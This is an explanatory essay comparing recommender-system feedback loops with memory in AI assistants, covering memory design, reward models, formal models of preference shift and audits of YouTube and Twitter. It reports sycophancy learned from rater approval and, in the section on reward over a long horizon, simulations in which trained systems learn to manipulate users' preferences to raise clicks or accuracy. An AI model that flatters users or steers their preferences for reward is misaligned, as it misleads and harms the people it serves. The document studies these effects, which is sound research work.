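# Recommender-system feedback loops as a guide to the effects of memory in AI assistants

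## How recommender feedback loops work and what assistant memory does

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders existing items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user, using records of past behaviour. Its choices influence what people click and watch, and it uses records of those clicks and views to make its next choices. This cycle is called a feedback loop. For more than a decade, critics have blamed such loops for narrowing what people see on social media and hardening their beliefs.

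AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, programs that write a reply to the text they are given. At first, these products started each conversation afresh. Between 2024 and 2026 their makers added memory, which is information about a user that the product keeps between conversations and later places in the model's input. Many researchers and policy analysts expected memory to create a feedback loop like the one in recommender systems, bringing flattery, narrowed information, shifted preferences and dependence. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends first on how the two technologies work, and they are more alike in outline than in detail.

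### One person, two systems

Suppose Ruth, who has never raced, decides in May to run a marathon in October. A friend has persuaded her to train in thin-soled "barefoot" shoes. For a month she watches running videos on a short-video feed every evening, and a few times a week she asks an assistant with memory for advice. Both systems go through the same steps: observe, infer, adapt, respond, update.

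The feed observes what Ruth does. She finishes a clip on barefoot running and skips one on cushioned shoes. TikTok's public description of its feed lists videos watched, finished, liked and skipped among the inputs. From these the system infers how likely she is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each video in a large pool. It also uses other people's behaviour: if another user engaged with two of the same videos as Ruth, the system may predict that she will engage with a third from that user's history. It adapts by combining the predictions into one score per video and sorting the pool by score. It responds by showing her the top of the list, after replacing consecutive videos that are too similar. Her reactions update the record and the cycle starts again. By the end of the month, barefoot running may fill much of her feed without her ever asking for it.

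The assistant observes what Ruth writes, including her mentions of the race, the shoes, her four runs a week and her liking for short answers. The software infers which of these facts will matter later and keeps a note of them. A week later, in a new chat, she types "What should I do this week?" The assistant adapts when the software adds the note to her question, and it responds with a short plan for a beginner whose race is in October. When she says she has dropped to three runs, the software updates the note. None of these steps requires predicting whether Ruth will enjoy the answer or come back tomorrow.

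In the fourth week her calf hurts, and she asks the assistant why. If its notes record her commitment to barefoot shoes, it might treat that choice as settled and recommend stretching, much as the feed has stopped showing her cushioned shoes. It might equally use the note to identify the barefoot shoes as a likely cause. An assistant without the note could not do that unless she mentioned the shoes again.

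### What a recommender optimises

Platforms mostly rank items by predicted engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. X has published its code, so outsiders can follow the calculation there more closely than on most platforms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) traces how the "For You" timeline begins with some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others that the software finds through models of the user's interests. Ranking models then estimate, for each candidate, the probability of each kind of engagement. A weighted sum turns those probabilities into a score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the main weights from the code that the company released in 2023:

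score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + further terms

The other terms cover profile clicks, video views and negative feedback. In an invented example, a quarrelsome post has a 2% chance of a reply from Ruth, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. Its score on the three main terms is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A pleasant post with chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30% scores about 0.25 and ranks lower, although she is three times as likely to like it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, the quarrelsome post scores 0.16 and the pleasant one ranks higher with about 0.21. The order reverses because the company changed the reply weight, while Ruth's behaviour and the model's predictions stayed the same.

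*Recommended Selves* (2026), a study of recommenders and personal authenticity, cites Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's observation that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. YouTube distinguishes whether viewers choose a video, how long they watch it and whether they enjoy it, and it measures enjoyment partly through surveys. Meta asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. A recommender that optimises only for viewing time is therefore a simplification and a poor baseline for judging assistants.

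A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information produced by a system's personalisation. The activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase around 2010 and used it as the title of a 2011 book. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear their own views repeated, often because they chose whom to listen to. Ruth is in an echo chamber if she joins a barefoot-running forum and reads nothing else, and in a filter bubble if her feed stops showing her the physiotherapists who disagree. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell how much of the narrowing comes from software.

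An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving them. Ruth may watch more barefoot videos in June because the feed has become better at matching tastes she already had, or because the videos she saw in May changed her tastes. Her click record could look the same in both cases. Mathematical models of preference drift are attempts to state this difficulty precisely.

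### How an assistant's memory works

A language model has weights, which are the numbers set during training, and a context, which is the text it reads before answering. Memory changes the context but not the weights. It works in four stages: writing, summarising, retrieval and insertion. Personalisation means using any information about a user to adapt the output to them. That information can come from memory or from other sources, such as an intake questionnaire.

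OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the first version of ChatGPT's memory as notes that the model wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. Claude also saves notes during the chat, either unprompted or on request, and files them under separate topics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it bars some information altogether, such as criminal history and government ID numbers. Ruth's sore calf would probably count as health information, so Claude might not remember her injury even if it remembered her shoes.

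The summarising stage differs more between products. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from past chats without being asked to remember anything. The current version also revises entries as time passes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July. Claude's older system rebuilt a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic replaced that system for most users in 2026. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the replacement as short files, one for each topic.

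Summaries can contain wrong inferences, especially when they are based on behaviour. Since January 2026, Google has let Gemini draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube data. Woodward (2026) warned in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini might conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when the parent loves a son who plays it. A video feed can make the same mistake. The more an assistant relies on behavioural data rather than on what people tell it, the more it infers tastes as a recommender does.

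Retrieval determines which remembered facts reach the model. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the response. Depending on plan and region, it can use past chats, saved notes, uploaded files, connected apps and custom instructions, which are standing directions the user writes. It may also use remembered details to word a web search, so memory can affect which outside sources the model reads. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The search appears as a visible step in the conversation. Claude's older summary went into every new standalone conversation, so a note about barefoot shoes would be in the context even when Ruth asked about her taxes.

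In the last stage, the software inserts the selected text, and the model reads it together with the question. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two answers to the same request for help with a trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT offers a general tour of landmarks, neighbourhoods and food markets. With a memory that the user photographs wildlife and dislikes cramped seating, it builds the trip around gardens and animal parks, and advises against a packed day of famous sights. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, and the second plan is plainly better for this traveller because it is narrower.

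OpenAI judges memory by whether the model carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. These standards don't measure whether remembered facts make the model too agreeable or its suggestions too uniform.

Users can inspect part of this process. Claude lists its saved topics in the settings, where a user can read, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT offers a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Gemini has labelled answers that used saved information, though Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label sometimes appears by mistake.

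### When memory arrived, and who has it on

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small group in February 2024, launched it that April and extended it to free users in September (OpenAI, *Dreaming*; *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). On 10 April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and in June it gave free users a lighter version. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the latest redesign on 4 June 2026. Gemini began using past chats by default on 13 August 2025 (9to5Google, 2025). Claude gained recall of earlier conversations the same month, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*, and free users got the feature on 2 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

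Memory is now on by default for Claude's personal plans. Most organisations that have joined since 31 October 2026 also start with it on for their members. Google turned on past-chat memory by default in the releases announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* and, later, *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, but access to email and photos stays off until the user connects those apps. OpenAI's help page lists the memory switches without giving a default for personal accounts, but its April 2025 announcement presented memory as opt-out.

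These defaults affect research as well as privacy. Many people have memory without choosing it, and those who switch it off may differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers would therefore learn little about memory's effects by simply comparing the two groups.

### Three timescales

People who compare assistants with recommenders often conflate three kinds of adaptation that work at different speeds. The fastest happens within a single chat. The model reads the whole conversation so far, so a user's objection to one answer affects the next, even with every memory feature switched off.

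Memory works between chats, over days or years. It changes the context for one person, and that person can usually correct it.

Retraining is slower still. The developer adjusts the weights, often with data from many users, and releases a new model to everyone. If Ruth's chats contributed to that training, deleting her notes afterwards does not reverse it.

Company policies link the last two. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's data setting allows it. Google trains Gemini on prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data, but not directly on a user's inbox or photo library. In Woodward's example, training teaches the model how to find a car's number plate in a photo when someone asks, but doesn't teach it the number. The setting that saves Gemini activity is on by default for adults, and Google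 uses a sample of their uploads to improve its services.

These timescales are closer together in a recommender. YouTube says its system learns every day from over 80 billion signals, so the predictions that rank Ruth's videos can change quickly with her behaviour and that of similar viewers. An assistant's memory also changes quickly, but no score for pleasing Ruth drives the change. Such scores are used in retraining, the slowest stage, where her reactions are a tiny part of the data.

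The scores come from training on human ratings. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number, r, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). That chance is 50% when the two numbers are equal and about 73% when A's is one point higher. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with a high r. This number, called the reward signal, reflects what raters preferred, which may differ from what was true or useful. If raters tend to favour answers that confirm their views, the assistant will learn to confirm users' views. This is called sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with, or flattery of, the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Developers can also take the signal from ordinary users' thumbs-up,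 which makes the method more like a recommender's use of likes.

If the assistant tells Ruth that her shoes are an excellent choice, training may have produced a model that praises everyone's shoes, or the model may have inferred from her notes which opinion she would like to hear. Repeating the question with memory off helps to separate the two, because any praise that remains cannot come from the notes. Frequency of use is a third factor, since someone who consults an assistant ten times a day meets its habits more often than someone who asks once a week, regardless of what either product has stored.

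### Structural differences

None of the differences between feeds and assistants is absolute. Feeds accept some stated wishes, through keyword filters and buttons such as "Not interested", and assistants collect some clicks, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Like an assistant's model, a feed's ranking model serves many users, but it uses each person's history to predict their reaction to every candidate item, whereas an assistant can answer without predicting the user's reaction. The stored information also differs in form. Google and Anthropic let people import a summary of themselves written by a rival assistant, which works because an assistant's notes are ordinary text that any model can read.

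| | Recommender feed | Assistant with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Selects from items that already exist | Generates new text for each request |
| Main evidence about the user | Clicks, viewing time and skips | Requests and facts that the user puts into words |
| Picture of the user | Predicted scores that the user does not see | Notes that the user can partly read, correct and delete |
| Adaptation to one person | Ranks the items separately for each user | Gives one shared model a different context for each user |

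## Formal models of how recommenders change preferences

A mathematical model specifies the user's tastes as well as the system's rules, so it distinguishes a feed that found Ruth's taste for barefoot running from one that produced it, even though the two look alike in her click record. Models published since 2019 describe two mechanisms. The first is preference amplification, in which a system that only maximises the chance of the next click strengthens tastes the user already has, because people come to like what they keep seeing. The second is an incentive to shift preferences. Some tastes yield more clicks than others, so a system rewarded for total clicks over a long period can gain by moving people towards those tastes.

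### A worked example

Suppose a feed shows Ruth one video a day, on either marathon training (topic B) or ultramarathons (topic C). Her probability of clicking on a B video is always 0.55. Her probability of clicking on a C video starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.05 each time she sees one, up to 0.90. These numbers are invented.

A next-click system compares 0.55 with 0.30 and shows B. Nothing has changed the next day, so it shows B again, and it never shows C. A system that maximises total clicks over a known number of showings compares sums instead:

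| Showings | Expected clicks from B | Expected clicks from C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.75 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 14.1 |

Over five showings, C earns fewer clicks than B. Over eleven the topics tie, and over twenty C earns more despite its poor start, because from the thirteenth showing Ruth clicks on it nine times in ten. Researchers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0, only the next click counts. If the showings go on indefinitely, C has a higher discounted total than B when γ exceeds about 0.855.

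A next-click system could still arrive at C by accident if it sometimes tries topics at random. Six showings of C bring Ruth's probability to 0.60, and from then on C is its best choice for the next click. If her liking for B also grew with exposure, showing B every day would strengthen it. The click totals don't measure whether any of this is good for Ruth, who might be delighted to discover ultramarathons.

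### Amplification by a next-click system

The simplest account of amplification comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. A user has an interest μ in each item, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and clicks with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ), the same curve that converts reward scores into raters' choices. In the simulations, each showing moves the interest by a small step δ:

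μ(next) = μ + δ after a click, and μ − δ after no click

When δ is positive, the expected change in interest is δ × (2 × P(click) − 1). At μ = 1, the click probability is 73%, so interest rises by 0.46δ on average. At μ = −1, it falls by the same amount. On average, interest moves away from zero, and it moves faster the further it is from zero.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest "weakly degenerate" if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting value, even if it sometimes returns, and "strongly degenerate" if it strays that far and does not return. They prove that some chance of rising whenever interest is above a threshold, and some chance of falling whenever it is below, is enough for the weak form. The strong form also needs steps of limited size and an average outward drift that doesn't fade at the extremes. Both results assume that the user never stops seeing the item.

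The recommender only affects how fast the user's interests run to extremes. In the simulations, a user saw 5 of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds, under five different recommenders. Interests ran to extremes fastest when the system picked the items whose appeal was growing fastest, and more slowly when it knew the user's current interests perfectly. They did so more slowly still under two standard methods that learn from clicks while trying less familiar items, and slowest under random recommendation. Under every recommender except the random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

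Accuracy therefore made things worse, and a little noise made them worse still. Random errors uncovered items in which interest would grow quickly but which a system with perfect knowledge of current tastes would have passed over, as might occur if the feed happened to show ultramarathons. More noise slowed the process. The best remedies were to explore at random continuously and to add new items so that the pool grows at least in proportion to time, which means no single item has to appear indefinitely.

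This model treats items as unrelated, but in real recommenders a click on one barefoot-running video raises the forecast for the others. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* and analyse matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of numbers. Multiplying the user's list u by the item's list x, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score s. The system forecasts the probability that the user will like the item as σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s). It then picks items at random with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so a high β fills the feed with the top-scoring items.

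The user's real probability of liking an item, π, differs from the forecast:

π(x) = σ(s) + g × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here g, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α is a scaling factor that keeps π between 0 and 1. α equals 1 − σ(s) when the score is positive or zero and σ(s) when it is negative. The drift function r has the same sign as the score, so the user likes items with positive scores somewhat more than the system forecasts and items with negative scores somewhat less. r shrinks at high and low scores, where opinions are already firm. With g = 0.5, an item that scores 0.5 has a forecast probability of 62% and a real probability of 79%, while an item that scores −0.5 has 38% and 21%.

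The system corrects its picture of the user in small steps that reduce the forecasting error. On average, each step is:

u(next) = u + η × Σ f(x) × [π(x) − σ(s)] × x

The sum runs over all items, f(x) is the probability of showing item x, and η is the learning rate, or step size. A fixed point is a value of u at which this correction is zero, so u stops changing. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough, the only fixed point is u = 0, a user with no preferences. This point is unstable, because from any other starting point the length of u grows at every step. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score grows in size and keeps its sign. The system raises its forecast from 62% towards 79%, but the higher score raises the real probability again, so the forecast never reaches it.

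Simulations with film and song ratings behaved as the theorem predicts. The user's probability of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1, and items close to the user's initial tastes came to dominate the feed. In simulations with artificial data, users who leaned towards a rare type of content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the pool, because ordinary items that resembled it led them to it.

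Much of this follows from the chosen form of r. If repetition bored people, r would have the opposite sign, and with small steps the scores would shrink towards zero. The theorem shows that a learning system does not damp a tendency to like what one sees, but it can't show that people have that tendency. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) criticises recent models of changing preferences on this ground, for leaving their psychological basis largely unexplained and making implausible predictions.

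Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal feed. After three weeks, the treated users were seeing less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions had risen by up to 2%.

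The researchers conclude that echo chambers can spoil the user's experience and that breaking them up can help. But the test measured exposure and interaction, not tastes. If the feed had taught these people to want borderline videos, taking the videos away should have lowered their engagement. Engagement rose instead, which fits the more modest explanation that the system had overestimated an interest and was showing too much of one thing.

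### Reward over a long horizon

Amplification pushes tastes further in the direction they already lean. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time, can produce the kind of detour that leads Ruth from B to C. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A news recommender can cause one by changing what its readers want or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Either way its accuracy improves, although its designers meant it to improve only by learning to predict readers better.

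Krueger and colleagues call an incentive of this kind hidden when it is present but does not affect what the system learns. In their small test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which adds half a point to its current reward and takes a full point off the next. An agent trained only on current reward should choose that action every time, and agents trained with ordinary learning algorithms nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. With this addition, many agents gave up the immediate half point. Those agents tended to have higher rewards at the time of selection, so their behaviour spread, even though each agent was still trained only on current reward.

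The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Readers grew more interested in whatever topic came first, and those who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner and changed their readers' interests faster and further, until one type of reader made up nearly the whole audience. Shifts also happened without the selection step in this training, because the researchers had built them into the simulation. The selection step increased them only among systems more than 60% accurate. A proposed remedy was to move the learners between separate environments so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

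The practical lesson applies to more than one training method. A company that tests several versions of a next-click feed and keeps the one with the best monthly retention is also running a selection loop by hand. The versions it keeps can be the ones that changed their users most profitably, even if no version plans ahead.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine systems that plan ahead. They trace the causal chain from recommendations to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to reward. By their definition, a system "exploits user tampering" if it learned to recommend something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition is useful because it distinguishes a system that happens to change users' preferences from one whose recommendations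 depend on being able to change them.

Their simulation has five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a left, a centre and a right news source. A strongly left-wing user clicks on left-wing articles 40% of the time at first and on the others 10% of the time. Citing field research on social media, the researchers assume a backlash in which each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75%. The system makes 30 recommendations and is rewarded for clicks.

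The system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user's preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them the left-wing articles they had become keener to read. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the backlash rule did not affect, got centrist articles. The system used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

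A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, scored about as well as the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a harmless one would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that manipulation added little, even in a simulation that made it easy to benefit from. An advantage that small might never show up in training on a real feed, where the data are noisier and there are thousands of other things to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstract. They think the danger comes from combining an algorithm that can learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones with a definition of success as engagement.

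### Estimating the shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to forecast, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. They also propose ways to judge those changes and train the recommender to avoid unwanted ones.

The forecast starts from records of what an existing system showed people and what they chose. These records do not include preferences, so the method assumes a choice model, a rule that links preferences to choices. A person's preferences u and an item x are both vectors, and the item's engagement value is their dot product, u·x. The probability that the person picks x is proportional to x's share of the slate (the selection on offer) multiplied by e^(β u·x). The higher β is, the more consistently people choose the best match.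 A neural network takes a person's history and produces a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice model turns this into a forecast of their next choice, and training adjusts the network to fit the forecasts to people's actual choices.

The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used. The recommender offers a slate, the network estimates the simulated person's preferences, and the software samples a choice based on them, adds it to the history and repeats. The researchers average many runs to predict how preferences would change. Two further networks estimate a person's initial preferences from later behaviour, and what those preferences would have become under a different recommender.

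Judging the result needs a standard, since people change their tastes all the time and often gladly. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good and bad changes. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and flag whatever departs from them. One baseline is no change at all from the initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the path that preferences would take under random recommendations. Ideally it would describe a person who knew of all the content and chose freely, and a random feed is a rough substitute. The distance from a baseline is:

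D = Σ E[u·x − u(safe)·x]

The sum runs over time, and x is the item the person chose under the new recommender. Suppose Ruth picks an ultramarathon video that is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 if she had spent the month with a random feed. That choice adds 0.7 to the distance.

To penalise the shift, the method subtracts both distances from the engagement that the recommender is trained to maximise. After rearrangement and rescaling, the quantity to maximise at each step is:

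E[u·x + ν₁ × u(initial)·x + ν₂ × u(random)·x]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. The recommender now gets the most reward for items that would also have appealed to the person under their earlier preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because the estimates could be checked against true preferences only in simulation. Tastes were points on a circle, starting around 130°. Users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Their choices were especially consistent when their tastes were near 80°, and even more so near 270°. Consistent choices brought more engagement, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards either point. The training data came from 10,000 histories of ten steps each.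 With a random feed, most users drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon system (γ = 0.99) moved them to near 270°, and the next-click system (γ = 0) had a weaker effect in the same direction.

| Recommender | Value under current tastes | Value under initial tastes | Value under random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
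| Next-click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but it recommended items that had no value under the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the items did have value under those preferences, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company paid by engagement would notice. It also means that the long-horizon system with the penalty produces less engagement than an ordinary system that optimizes for the next click.

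Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the recommender trained only on the learned model of them, as a company would have to, the penalised version still did far better, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model was less dependable for detecting problems. Its estimate of the unpenalised system's sum was 7.17, more than twice the true value, although it still ranked the two systems correctly.

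These results depend on several assumptions, including that the choice model is roughly right. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they note that not every real setting will have this property. The random-feed baseline is cautious enough that it would flag a person who discovered a lifelong hobby through a good recommendation.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

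The best-known version of the incentive argument predates most of these simulations. It appears in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the Carroll paper. Russell writes that social media algorithms typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. The algorithm's solution, Russell argues, is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. On this account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make people extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Computing's *Social media* reports that Russell repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures.

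The claim does not follow as worded, because click-through in Russell's sense concerns the items currently on the screen, and the system that maximises it never shows Ruth topic C. The claim would require a reward that adds up over time, or a selection loop that has the same effect. Some platforms may meet that condition. Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, and researchers at YouTube have published work on long-term rewards. X's published formula, by contrast, adds up predicted reactions to a single post.

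Predictability is a second weak point, because a person who reliably ignores everything is perfectly predictable but earns a platform nothing. Krueger and colleagues scored their news recommender on accuracy, so more predictable readers directly improved its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded their system for clicks, and it learned to raise the click rate. Carroll and colleagues designed their users to be more consistent at certain points on the circle. None of these studies tested whether people with extreme views click more reliably.

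*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but that current ones probably don't. Changing people is hard, and any gain an algorithm made by doing so would be lost among random noise and the much larger gains from matching the tastes people already have. The post adds that introducing someone to a new channel gives them information, which is different from changing what they want. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation lends some support to the doubt about current systems, since the crude policy nearly matched the manipulative one.

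People could still become more predictable even if the system has no incentive to make them so. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, a user's probability of liking each item moves towards 0 or 1 under a system that only tries to predict accurately. Extreme posts may also attract immediate clicks, in which case a feed that optimises for the next click will show them for that reason alone, and amplification will then push users' preferences further in that direction. Franklin (2022) similarly suggests in lecture slides that the changes are often unintended but benefit the systems' owners by making users easier to predict. The outcome Russell predicts could therefore arise with or without such an incentive, so finding it in real feeds through audits or field experiments would not confirm Russell's explanation.

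### Conditions for an assistant

Three conditions from these models determine which mechanism could operate in an assistant:

1. **Reward tied to user reactions.** Training raises a score that depends on what users approve of, click on or come back for.
2. **Reward summed across sessions.** The score for today's answer includes the user's reactions in later conversations.
3. **Influence on later reactions.** Today's answer changes what the user will like or ask for in future.

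Amplification requires reward tied to reactions and influence on later reactions. The incentive to shift preferences requires all three.

Training on approval can satisfy the condition about reactions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats approval, like clicks and watch time, as feedback that a system might learn to obtain through manipulation, and Krueger and colleagues warn that the problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback. Experiments have tested this by training language models on simulated users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also says that a language model can pick up manipulative habits even when none of the three conditions holds, by imitating the human writing it was trained on.

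Memory does not give an assistant a reward to pursue, but it could amplify preferences as a reward would. If Ruth's notes record that she likes barefoot running, the assistant may suggest it more, she may talk about it more, and the notes on it may grow. In the recommender models, this loop occurs because the system's predictions must follow clicks. With an assistant, the loop occurs only if the assistant favours the tastes recorded in the notes, and the assistant need not do this, as with Ruth's sore calf. Whether suggestions influence people's later reactions likewise depends on the people, and cannot be determined from a description of the software.

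The condition that reward is summed across sessions is the hardest to meet. A reward learned from raters' comparisons scores only one answer, which corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 0. The training horizon stays the same even if the assistant remembers a user for a year. A developer would lengthen the horizon by training on whether users return the following week, or by comparing versions on monthly use and keeping the most used.

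## Audits and field experiments on recommender systems

The models of preference change assume that what a feed shows people alters what they want. Researchers have looked for such effects on real and imitation feeds, mostly on YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), and mostly in politics. They measure three outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence. Exposure is what people see, feeling is the emotion or hostility they report, and belief is what they think is true or ought to happen. Ruth's feed could fill up with barefoot running, and the physiotherapists who warn against it could start to annoy her, without changing her opinion on whether thin soles prevent injuries. Popular accounts of filter bubbles tend to infer changes in belief from exposure alone.

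### Audits of YouTube with automated accounts

An audit records what a recommender offers under controlled conditions. Many audits of YouTube responded to a 2018 *New York Times* article in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that the site leads viewers to ever more extreme versions of whatever they start with. One of Tufekci's examples was that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

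Audits disagree about whether recommendations steer users toward partisan or extreme content. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of 800 political channels in which Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos. It also lists a study that found a filter bubble, strongest for right-leaning users. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues review this literature and say that the videos became only slightly more extreme as an account followed one recommendation after another.

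Audits like these show what the recommender offered, but not what the same person would have watched without it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tries to fill that gap. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a US panel, 32 of them centrist and 93 with far-right videos. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three each followed a different rule, choosing the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation or a random homepage recommendation. The researchers attribute the difference in partisanship between the person's videos and a rule-following bot's videos to the person's own preferences.

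The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60 videos. For the bot that took the top recommendation, each far-right video added about 0.003 to the difference. The scores had a standard deviation (their typical spread) of 0.08, so twenty far-right videos would add about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium.

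A second experiment measured how long earlier viewing continues to affect YouTube's recommendations after a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, and the length of the earlier history made no difference. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

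These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. More fundamentally, the method treats the real person's next 60 videos as a measure of preference. If earlier recommendations helped form that preference, the method would still attribute it to the person. The study is good evidence that YouTube was not pulling these viewers further to the right than they were going anyway, but it can't explain how they acquired those tastes.

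Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) describes a later audit with a similar result. A team led by Mert Can Cakmak classified 685,842 short videos and found that recommendations tended to lead viewers of political content towards entertainment.

### What engagement ranking selected on Twitter

Twitter's engagement-based ranking favoured divisive posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 users in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

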